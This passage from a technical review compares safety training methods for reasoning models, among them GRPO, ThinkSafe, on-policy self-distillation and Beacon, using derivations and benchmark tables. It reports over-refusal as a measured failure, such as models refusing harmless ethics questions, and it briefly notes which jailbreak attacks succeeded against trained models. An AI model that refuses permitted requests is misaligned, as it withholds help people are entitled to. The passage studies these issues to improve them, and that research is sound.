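But they found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between KL divergence and forgetting. One of their baselines also fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. They sampled answers from the original model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. These answers correspond to the nearby target in the digit example, yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost with a larger model's answers. Its KL divergence was also almost ten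 times that of GRPO. So training toward a nearby target doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the original, perhaps because repeated training on a fixed sample overshoots the target. Generating fresh answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting.

Developers might therefore get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the SFT loss and makes the training data more like the model's own output. ThinkSafe trains the model on safety traces it writes itself.

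The theory fits the STAR-1 comparison only loosely. Jia and colleagues cite it to explain why SFT harmed reasoning, but they do not report how far any model moved from its starting point. The theory correctly predicts that R1's traces should do little harm to a model distilled from R1. But it would also predict more harm to Qwen3-8B, and that model's average reasoning score rose slightly. About 20 updates at a low learning rate may have been too few to cause much forgetting.

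### Does reasoning training leave safety intact?

The same theory suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics should do little damage to a model's existing safety behaviour. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon Web Services, tested this using reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for mathematics and coding.

Their analysis treats each response as following one of several possible paths $R$. Path $R$ solves the task with probability $g(R)$ and is safe with probability $s(R)$. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal policy multiplies each path's original probability by $w(R) = e^{g(R)/\beta}$, up to a normalising constant. The change in safety is then

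$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s(R)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s(R)] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s(R),\, w(R))}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w(R)]}.$$

If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

This is correct but offers limited reassurance, because it assumes independence and the fallback bound for cases where that assumption fails can be too loose to help. If the original model solves a problem half the time and training makes it always succeed, the bound allows safety to change by 100 percentage points. The analysis also finds the best policy for each prompt separately, so it does not cover how training a real network on mathematics changes parameters that also determine its response to a harmful request.

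Cho and colleagues used five sets of harmful prompts to test models before and after training. The rate of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the models trained by reinforcement learning, but rose by 24.7 points in s1.1 and OpenThinker, two 32-billion-parameter models trained by SFT on reasoning data.

The result on the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts, differs from the average. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate there from 9.9% to 15.7%, a difference almost four times its standard error. The two SFT models did much worse on the same prompts, at 27.5% and 50.3%.

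The SFT models also improved far more at reasoning. Cho and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one extra problem, while the SFT models reached 53.3% and 60.0%. Reinforcement learning may have preserved safety partly because it changed this model so little. A fair comparison would compare the two methods at equal gains in reasoning, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for other abilities.

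*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned ones and found that reasoning training typically worsened at least one aspect of trustworthiness, whether developers used SFT, GRPO-style training or distillation. In one especially severe case, SFT raised refusals of short, harmless questions about ethics from 0.5% to 82.7%.

### How much the STAR-1 comparison proves

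The largest gap in Jia and colleagues' study is that they did not measure over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score 1.0 on AIR-Bench, and reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone can push a model towards refusing everything, as happened in early TARS runs. The general preference reward may have limited the problem by favouring considerate responses, but nothing in the training rewarded the model for answering harmless requests. Yun and colleagues found that SFT on STAR-1 also increases over-refusal. Without results on harmless prompts for both methods, it is unclear whether the 0.07 advantage on AIR-Bench reflects better judgement or more refusals.

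The AttaQ results do not settle the question, because AttaQ's scorer is also a general preference model, and training against one such model may improve scores from another by teaching a style that both score highly. The advantage of reinforcement learning on AttaQ was also very small. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for reporting refusal rates without confidence intervals, and Jia and colleagues also give none for their safety scores. They acknowledge that they did not test targeted jailbreaks, where STAIR and RECAP gained most over supervised training.

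The two methods also used different amounts of compute. Supervised training ran for five epochs over 1,000 examples in batches of 256, or about 20 updates. Reinforcement learning ran for 500 episodes, but the paper does not define an episode. If an episode is one pass through the prompts, the policy generated at least 500,000 responses.

The two methods also learned from different information. SFT used R1's traces, which GPT-4o had helped select, while reinforcement learning used scores from Skywork, a reward model trained on human preferences. To separate the reward's effect from the algorithm's, researchers could sample responses from the model, keep those that Skywork scores highest, and run SFT on them, with fresh samples each epoch. If this matched reinforcement learning, the advantage would come from the reward and the model's own data, and developers could get it with a much simpler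 training loop.

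## ThinkSafe's self-generated traces against GRPO

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that supervised training on a model's own responses can rival reinforcement learning. Researchers at KAIST and the game company KRAFTON released the method in January 2026 and have since revised it. A reasoning model writes its own safety traces before training starts, and is then trained on them with ordinary SFT. In a test on one very small model, ThinkSafe produced a safer model than GRPO did, in about a seventh of the time.

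### Traces from a frozen copy

ThinkSafe takes its harmful and benign prompts from SafeChain. It adds an instruction before each harmful prompt only: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A frozen copy of the model writes one response to each prompt. Llama Guard checks every response, and ThinkSafe discards those labeled unsafe. It trains the model on the rest with the instruction removed, as deliberative alignment does with its policy text.

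The filter rejected only 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful prompts, 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's and 12.9% of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model's. These models can usually write an acceptable refusal when instructed to. But the instruction also reveals that the prompt is harmful, so the model can assume this in its trace instead of working it out. Two other instructions, which told Qwen3-0.6B to evaluate the risks or examine the intent before refusing, both produced a less safe model than the plain instruction to refuse.

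When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from the refusals but kept them in the benign responses, Qwen3-4B's average reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts how the model normally reasons.

### What the theorem proves

Lee and colleagues argue that a model's own traces change it less than a teacher's do. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the frozen model's distribution over responses, $\alpha$ the probability that a response passes the guard, and $p^+$ the distribution over passing responses only. Any distribution $r$ of passing responses then satisfies

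$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = \log\frac{1}{\alpha} + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^+).$$

The first term is the smallest distance from the model that any safe target can have. The second is zero only if $r = p^+$, so the closest safe target is the model's own distribution with the unsafe responses removed, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' account of forgetting.

ThinkSafe uses this target on benign prompts. On harmful prompts, the instruction makes passing responses more common but also changes their mix. Suppose a model complies with a request 90% of the time, gives an explained refusal 6% of the time and a curt refusal 4% of the time. Its passing responses are then 60% explained and 40% curt. With the instruction, it complies 10% of the time, gives an explained refusal 18% of the time and a curt refusal 72% of the time. The share of responses that pass rises from 10% to 90%, but 80% of the passing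 responses are now curt. The extra divergence is $0.8\log 2 + 0.2\log\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.33$. A teacher that always explains would have an extra divergence of $\log(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$, so ThinkSafe is closer to the target than that teacher, but further from it than a teacher that matched the original 60–40 mix, which would have no extra divergence.

The theorem adds this up over all prompts. If a share $\lambda$ of them are harmful, the teacher's average divergence exceeds ThinkSafe's by

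$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H),$$

where $G_b$ and $G_h$ are the teacher's extra divergence on benign and harmful prompts and $H$ is the extra divergence that the instruction causes. ThinkSafe's data is closer to the original model only when this quantity is positive. The evidence that it is positive in practice is indirect. Qwen3-1.7B finds ThinkSafe's traces much more predictable than STAR-1's, with a perplexity of 1.55 against 7.35, though stock refusals would also be predictable.

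The theorem also does not show that training reaches the target, or that staying close on these prompts preserves mathematical performance, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They do bound how much the trained model's average score on a benign prompt can change, by $(1-\alpha) + \sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $\delta$ is the divergence between the target and the trained model over a whole response. If $\delta = 2$, the bound is above 100 percentage points, so it places no limit on the change. A 1,000-token response reaches $\delta = 2$ with an average divergence of only 0.002 per token.

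An experiment with swapped data is more persuasive. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when it trained on traces that the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model had written with the same recipe. Its accuracy fell well below the R1 model's own, so copying a weaker reasoner does not fully explain the loss.

Some of ThinkSafe's preserved reasoning probably comes from its use of LoRA, which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights fixed. With LoRA, Qwen3-0.6B's score on MATH500 fell by about one point. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the recipe with full-parameter training, and the score fell from 75.7% to 62.3%. This test allowed much shorter responses, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Full-parameter training also made the model much safer, reducing harmful responses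 on HarmBench to 7.6%, compared with 40.4% in the adapter version.

### Filtering without the instruction

Training on self-generated data did not by itself make Qwen3-8B safer. Lee and colleagues also sampled responses from the model without the refusal instruction, filtered them and trained it on the rest. Their safety average combines the rates of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak with the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts, so lower is better. The average was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on these responses and 4.5% with ThinkSafe.

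The unsteered run used SafeChain's stricter filter, which keeps a prompt only if all five responses are safe, and this exaggerates the contrast. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%, while one that it handles safely 95% of the time passes with probability 77%. Training therefore concentrated on prompts that the model already handled safely most of the time. A fairer test would sample each prompt until one safe response appeared, which would also give the target that the theory identifies as closest.

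### A correction for every token

On-policy self-distillation sits between SFT and reinforcement learning. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced it for mathematics, where a copy of the model sees a reference solution and uses it to correct the model's attempt. For safety, the copy sees the refusal instruction instead. The policy writes a response to the bare prompt, and at each token training moves its predictions towards those of the instructed copy. With $I$ as the instruction and $p$ as the frozen copy, the loss in Lee and colleagues' version is

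$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid I, x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Suppose the policy is reasoning about how to forge a prescription. It gives probability 0.7 to "First", which would begin the instructions, and 0.3 to "But", which would begin an objection. The instructed copy gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so the loss at that token is $0.7\log 7 + 0.3\log\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.03$. The loss is zero at any token where the two assign the same probabilities.

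This method corrects a response at the word where it goes wrong, whereas GRPO would give the whole response a single advantage. It also works when every rollout is unsafe, and it needs no reward model. Unlike SFT, it always corrects the policy's own current output.

### The comparison on Qwen3-0.6B

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO and on-policy self-distillation on the smallest Qwen3 model. They measured reasoning by the average score on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA.

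| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.65% | 43.97% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |

ThinkSafe was 7 points better than GRPO on safety but almost 2 points worse on reasoning. The variant with a KL term nearly closed the reasoning gap and was the safest of all. On benign prompts, it replaces the SFT loss, which uses only the token that the frozen model sampled, with a penalty for deviating from that model's full next-token probabilities. This gives the policy more precise information about its original behaviour and takes an extra 0.4 hours.

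The GRPO baseline was not strong. Its reward combined Llama Guard's estimate of whether the response was safe with a format check, so it did not penalize refusing a harmless question, unlike the rewards in TARS and AlphaAlign. The KL coefficient was 0.04, 40 times the value in TARS, which may have kept the policy from moving far enough to become safe. Lee and colleagues tried only this reward design, with adapter training.

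The hours also depend on the set-up. ThinkSafe's figure includes 0.45 hours to generate its data once, while GRPO generates eight responses per prompt throughout training. Self-distillation surprisingly took longest, even though it needs only one response at a time. Lee and colleagues attribute this to repeated generation and scoring by the copy, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, self-distillation used far fewer generated tokens than GRPO because responses were limited to 1,024 tokens for self-distillation and 16,000 for GRPO.

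Shorter responses can also be enough for safety. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B by self-distillation on 6,400 responses, which took 0.42 hours to generate on two H200 graphics cards with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The 37.2 hours therefore reflect one long training run more than the method.

### Self-distillation and the safety tax

Fu and colleagues tested self-distillation more widely. Their version, OPSA, also instructs the copy on benign prompts, telling it to answer helpfully and not to refuse. They compared it with ThinkSafe on five models, using the same prompts and full-parameter training for both. Their reasoning average includes two coding tests.

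| Model | Method | Harmful responses | Wrongful refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | ThinkSafe | 19.0% | 14.8% | 44.3% |
| | OPSA | 15.4% | 6.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ThinkSafe | 13.8% | 4.6% | 67.8% |
| | OPSA | 3.9% | 11.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 1.1% | 8.1% | 83.3% |
| | OPSA | 1.9% | 6.2% | 86.6% |
| Distilled R1 1.5B | ThinkSafe | 42.0% | 13.9% | 57.6% |
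| | OPSA | 32.3% | 6.3% | 60.9% |
| Distilled R1 8B | ThinkSafe | 10.0% | 8.0% | 71.1% |
| | OPSA | 8.8% | 4.1% | 71.8% |

OPSA scored higher on reasoning in every case, by 3 points on average, and its combined safety score was 4 points higher. This is good evidence that correcting fresh responses does less damage than imitating stored ones, even when the same model wrote both. But more than half of the reasoning gain comes from one coding test, HumanEval, on which each model attempted each of the 164 problems once. The gains on GSM8K and MATH500 average 0.9 and 1.5 points. OPSA also wrongly refused more often on Qwen3-1.7B. The study has no GRPO baseline.

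The choice of instruction matters a great deal. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. On Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction worked for 11% of prompts and a strict one for 77.5%. After training with only 96 harmful prompts, the model gave harmful responses to 73% of HarmBench with the mild instruction and 5% with the strict one. They used HarmBench both to choose the instruction and to test the model, so the 5% figure may be slightly too low. The chosen instruction also forbids the model to offer "a safer or educational version", which teaches it the bare refusals that OpenAI's safe-completion training tries to avoid.

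The instructed copy and the original Qwen3-0.6B differ most in the first ten tokens and much less after about 30, so most of the correction falls at the start of the response. Accordingly, OPSA did best against attacks that supply a compliant opening, which never succeeded against the OPSA-trained 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. But the PAIR attack succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

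Liu and colleagues found that the longer the policy's unsafe opening, the less often the instructed copy could steer the response back to safety. They also found that much of the disagreement between the copy and the policy was about style, not safety. EOPSA therefore starts with responses of 128 tokens, allows longer ones once the copy can steer at least 75% of them back to safety, and trains only on words that signal a turn towards caution, about 2% of the total. On Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA produced safe responses 91.2% of the time, compared with 83.5% for ordinary self-distillation, and its reasoning score was 61.7%, compared with 60.5%.

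### A GRPO baseline with a reward for helpfulness

*EOPSA* also includes a better-designed GRPO run, in which Llama Guard scores responses to harmful prompts and GPT-4o scores responses to benign ones. The safety column averages four benchmarks, and the reasoning column covers mathematics, science and coding.

| Model and training | Safe responses | Wrongful refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
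| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 SFT | 88.3% | 22.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe | 79.5% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 83.7% | 13.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 71.4% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, STAR-1 SFT | 92.8% | 13.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe | 93.0% | 2.8% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 95.1% | 7.4% | 71.9% |
| Distilled R1 7B, untrained | 45.2% | 1.4% | 66.7% |
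| Distilled R1 7B, STAR-1 SFT | 92.0% | 29.2% | 66.3% |
| Distilled R1 7B, ThinkSafe | 70.4% | 4.2% | 64.8% |
| Distilled R1 7B, GRPO | 85.4% | 8.2% | 65.7% |

Here GRPO was safer than ThinkSafe on all three models, by 2 to 15 points, and refused more harmless requests. Recalculating Lee and colleagues' safety average from these results also puts GRPO ahead each time, with 9.9% against 12.5% on Qwen3-1.7B, 2.8% against 3.3% on Qwen3-4B and 12.8% against 25.4% on the distilled model. ThinkSafe kept more reasoning ability on Qwen3-4B and less on the distilled model. Its safety advantage over GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B therefore doesn't seem to be general, whereas its low rate of over-refusal holds up well. (The Beacon researchers also compare the two on larger models.)

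STAR-1 looks much stronger here than in Lee and colleagues' tests, where it barely improved the same distilled model's safety average, from 43.7% to 38.0% (lower is safer). They trained their baselines with adapters too. At their batch size of 8, STAR-1's 1,000 examples give about 625 updates, against roughly 15,000 for ThinkSafe, so their comparison probably understates how much a teacher's traces can improve safety. STAR-1's over-refusal remains a serious drawback.

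### Knowledge the model must already have

Both ThinkSafe and self-distillation depend on the model's ability to refuse well when told to. Lee and colleagues expect this to fail on base models without safety training, which might first need a teacher or reinforcement learning. Both methods also need prompts already labelled harmful or benign, and in ThinkSafe, any unsafe response that gets past the guard becomes a training example.

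A model that can refuse when instructed may not learn to refuse without the instruction. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model wrote refusals that passed the guard for 87% of ThinkSafe's harmful prompts. After adapter training on these refusals, it still gave harmful responses to 74.1% of StrongREJECT prompts, down from 82.1%. In Fu and colleagues' tests, full-parameter training lowered the figure to 57.5%, and OPSA lowered it to 47.3%.

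## Beacon and why GRPO stalls on uniformly unsafe answers

Self-distillation can correct a model even when all of its responses to a prompt are unsafe, but GRPO can't because it learns only from differences within a group of responses. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, which researchers at East China Normal University, Baidu and several other institutions released in October 2026, analyses this weakness and proposes a method called Beacon. Beacon is a hybrid of imitation and reinforcement learning that combines a modified form of GRPO with a supervised loss on ThinkSafe's self-generated refusals. In the researchers' tests it was safer than GRPO or ThinkSafe alone, but the evidence for their explanation of why it works is much weaker.

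### The chance of a mixed group

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy responds safely to a particular harmful prompt, and suppose it writes $G$ independent rollouts. All of them are safe with probability $p^G$, and all of them are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that the group contains both kinds is therefore

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.05$ and 8% at $p = 0.01$. Larger groups raise this chance, but at $p = 0.01$ it takes about 230 rollouts to reach 90%.

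With yes-or-no rewards, if all eight responses are safe or all eight are unsafe, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The model has little left to learn from the prompt when all eight are safe, but when all eight are unsafe, it has failed completely and gets no correction. The researchers call this advantage collapse.

Beacon first ran ordinary GRPO with yes-or-no safety rewards on harmful prompts and found that about half of the response groups were entirely unsafe. If every prompt had the same probability $p$ of a safe response, $p$ would be only about 0.08. Yet before training, the four models in its main tests responded safely at least a third of the time on every safety benchmark. The unsafe responses probably cluster on certain prompts, where the model almost always complies, though the training prompts may also be harder than the benchmarks.

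The same thing happens in mathematics when a problem is too hard or too easy. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 28% to 45% of training batches collapsed across models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Over 245 training runs, the collapse rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. This relationship may partly reflect how well the difficulty of the problems suited each model.

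The formula is of limited use for predicting safety training because it describes one prompt at one moment, while all prompts share the same network. If the model learns to refuse plain requests, $p$ may also rise on disguised ones, and their groups will start to contain both safe and unsafe answers. QA-LIGN's GRPO stage, for example, made large gains even though its starting model complied with most plain harmful requests.

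The formula also matters less when rewards are graded. If all eight responses are unsafe but their scores differ slightly, GRPO's scaling still turns the small differences into full-sized advantages, the weakness that TARS's tolerance reduces. He and colleagues prove the general version of this. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero, the squared advantages in a group add up to

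$$\frac{G\,\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\epsilon)^2}.$$

This is close to $G$ unless $\sigma$ is about as small as $\epsilon$, so the advantages vanish only when the rewards are almost identical. With graded scores, a uniformly unsafe group usually still produces an update, but the update favours the least unsafe responses. That might lead the model gradually towards safety, or it might reinforce noise in the scores. Beacon uses graded scores, as did the GRPO baseline of Lee and colleagues. That baseline still performed poorly on Qwen3-0.6B, so vanishing advantages can't be the only reason GRPO sometimes does badly.

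### How an entropy bonus spreads unsafe answers

The second failure the researchers describe is unsafe diversification. On difficult prompts, their GRPO-trained models kept giving unsafe responses, and those responses became more varied in meaning as training continued.

They blame the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its output varied. Its purpose is to stop the policy from settling too early on one way of responding. When every advantage in a group is zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty remain. With weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the policy then maximises

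$$\gamma\, H(\pi_\theta) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Writing both terms as sums over responses gives $\beta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - (\beta+\gamma)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

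The exponent is below 1 whenever there is an entropy bonus, so probability shifts from common responses to rare ones. Beacon sets both weights to 1, which makes the exponent one half. Suppose the model can give only two responses: direct instructions for a crime, with probability 0.9, and a short story containing the same instructions, with probability 0.1. Taking square roots and rescaling changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which makes the model's responses more varied but no safer.

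This result assumes that every response within the model's reach is unsafe. If the model also refuses 1% of the time, and the other two responses keep their 9-to-1 ratio, the same calculation raises the refusal's probability to about 7%. The chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe responses then rises from 8% to 46%, and GRPO can reinforce the refusals in those groups. Raising entropy does not favor safe responses over unsafe ones, so it helps only if some safe responses are within reach.

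Work on mathematics suggests that exploration can be most useful on hard prompts. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a moderate entropy bonus improved accuracy on competition problems but reduced it on easy ones. Their method therefore gives a larger bonus to problems that the model usually fails. They also found that at a weight of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly and responses became much longer. Beacon's weight is ten times that, although its strong KL penalty should limit the effect.

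Most GRPO recipes would not have this problem. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* notes that recent reinforcement learning recipes for language models mostly omit the entropy bonus, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that the original GRPO does not include one. Without the bonus, the exponent in the formula is 1, and the policy moves back towards the reference model on a prompt whose answers are all unsafe. That is still a failure, because the reference model is unsafe on that prompt, but it involves no diversification. Switching the bonus off would be the obvious control, but the researchers report no such run.

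### Beacon's four changes

Beacon makes four changes to GRPO. One selects rollouts, one adds supervised examples, and the other two are meant to prevent over-refusal.

The selection step sorts the eight rollouts for a prompt by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the three pairs with the widest gaps, which always means dropping the two middle rollouts. In the earlier example, the two safe responses each had an advantage of $+1.73$ and the six unsafe ones $-0.58$. Dropping the middle pair removes two unsafe responses, leaving a total weight of $+3.46$ on the safe side and $-2.31$ on the unsafe side. Under plain GRPO, the two sides would balance. The selection step therefore gives extra weight to whichever outcome is rarer, but it has no such effect on a uniform group because every gap is zero.

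*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar idea, but to save memory and communication. The method generates many rollouts, which takes few resources, and trains only on the subset whose rewards vary most. The main result is that GRPO reaches its best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. Beacon keeps six of its eight rollouts, so it saves little memory or communication.

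The supervised part is the one that directly addresses uniformly unsafe groups. For each harmful prompt, Beacon takes the reference response $y^*$ from ThinkSafe's data, including its reasoning trace, and adds

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

to the GRPO objective. This is the SFT objective averaged over the $T$ tokens of the reference. If all eight rollouts are equally bad, the policy still learns to make a particular safe response more likely.

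Beacon presents these references as a supplement for when GRPO's signal collapses, but its algorithm adds the supervised loss on every harmful prompt, even when the group is mixed. When the group is uniform and the rewards are binary, this loss is the only thing pushing the model towards safety, and the model learns the same thing from that prompt as it would under ThinkSafe. Beacon's success would therefore not show that reinforcement learning alone can solve the hardest prompts.

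The third change is to the reward. As in TARS, harmful and harmless prompts have separate rewards and a badly formatted response gets zero. ArmoRM, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, scores the trace and answer for safety, usefulness and honesty. On a harmful prompt, the reward is the safety score. On a harmless one, it is either the safety score or the average of all three scores, whichever is lower. Three invented responses to a question about storing bleach show the effect:

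| Response | Safety | Usefulness | Honesty | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sound advice | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Confident advice that is dangerous | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A reward for safety alone would rank the refusal first. The combined reward prefers the sound advice and still puts the dangerous answer last.

Finally, Beacon adds a KL penalty on harmless prompts to keep the policy close to its original behaviour there. It leaves out harmful prompts on the grounds that a penalty would restrict the changes that make the model safer. However, the underlying GRPO objective already has a KL penalty with a weight of 1 on all prompts, so harmful prompts are still penalised. The new penalty adds another 1 on the harmless ones. Even the penalty on harmful prompts is 1,000 times as strong as in TARS.

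Training uses small adapters on the query and value layers, as in ThinkSafe. It runs for 4,500 steps with nine prompts per step, which is about one pass through a dataset of ThinkSafe's size. This generates 324,000 rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens each. ThinkSafe makes three passes over its traces, so Beacon's advantage doesn't come from repeating the references more often.

### Results on four models

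The study reuses the four-part safety average of Lee and colleagues, here called average safety error, and their four reasoning tests.

| Model and training | Average safety error | XSTest refusals | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 22.6% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, STAR-1 SFT | 20.4% | 6.8% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 24.9% | 0.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe | 5.1% | 2.8% | 77.2% |
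| Qwen3-4B, Beacon | 1.7% | 1.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.6% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 SFT | 15.4% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 15.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 4.5% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Beacon | 1.9% | 1.2% | 80.6% |
| Distilled R1 7B, untrained | 43.7% | 1.2% | 69.2% |
| Distilled R1 7B, STAR-1 SFT | 38.0% | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Distilled R1 7B, GRPO | 24.7% | 6.4% | 67.5% |
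| Distilled R1 7B, ThinkSafe | 29.5% | 0.4% | 69.6% |
| Distilled R1 7B, Beacon | 16.3% | 0.4% | 70.5% |
| Distilled R1 8B, untrained | 39.1% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| Distilled R1 8B, STAR-1 SFT | 13.6% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| Distilled R1 8B, GRPO | 16.1% | 25.6% | 63.3% |
| Distilled R1 8B, ThinkSafe | 19.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Distilled R1 8B, Beacon | 6.3% | 0.4% | 67.9% |

Beacon has the lowest safety error and the highest reasoning average on every model, with little over-refusal. It leads ThinkSafe by about 3 points on the two Qwen models, where ThinkSafe had already removed most of the errors, and by 13 points on each distilled model. The distilled models initially wrote less reliable refusals and had more to gain from further training.

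Plain GRPO does not consistently beat supervised training. On the Qwen models, it is far behind ThinkSafe. It makes the 7-billion-parameter distilled model almost 5 points safer than ThinkSafe does, but lowers the model's reasoning average by 1.7 points, while ThinkSafe raises it slightly. On the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, GRPO reduces the safety error to 16.1%, but the trained model refuses a quarter of the harmless prompts and loses more than 4 points on reasoning. STAR-1 does better on all three measures for that model.

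The average safety error partly hides this trade-off because over-refusal makes up only a quarter of the average. A model that refused every prompt would have a safety error of 25%, which is better than either distilled model before training. On the three harmful-prompt benchmarks alone, GRPO does better than STAR-1 on the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, with an average harmful response rate of 13.0% against 14.1%. STAR-1 has the lower overall error because GRPO refuses more harmless requests.

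Beacon's reasoning gains need a similar qualification. Qwen3-8B's average rises by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the increase comes from GSM8K and GPQA, while accuracy on AIME and MATH500 barely changes. Every other method in the comparison also raises this model's GPQA score by at least 7 points, including training on fixed traces that lead straight to a refusal. Such traces seem unlikely to teach graduate-level science, so a likelier explanation is that the untrained model often loses marks for how it presents its answers, and that almost any further training fixes this. The results are good evidence that Beacon does little harm to reasoning, but weak evidence that it improves it.

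### A weak GRPO baseline

Plain GRPO made Qwen3-4B less safe overall, even though the training rewarded safety. Its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate on the same benchmark fell from 4.5% to 2.2%.

GRPO doesn't seem to stall at a high error rate in general. By the same four-part average, the GRPO baseline in *EOPSA* reached 2.8% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.9% here. Differences in testing probably don't explain the gap, because the two studies' figures for ThinkSafe on that model are close, at 3.3% and 5.1%.

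The settings are a more likely cause. A KL weight of 1, 25 times the already heavy weight in Lee and colleagues' GRPO baseline, holds the policy close to an unsafe starting point, and an entropy weight of 1 adds randomness. The reward could matter too. The preliminary runs used binary rewards, but the researchers don't specify the reward for the GRPO baseline in the main comparison.

The researchers also tried several other methods on Qwen3-8B. Three of them, NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO, change how GRPO computes or normalises its advantages:

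| Training | Average safety error | XSTest refusals | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| NGRPO | 16.1% | 2.4% | 78.5% |
| GDPO | 16.1% | 1.6% | 77.6% |
| MDP-GRPO | 16.5% | 2.4% | 78.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 12.5% | 1.6% | 78.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 4.5% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
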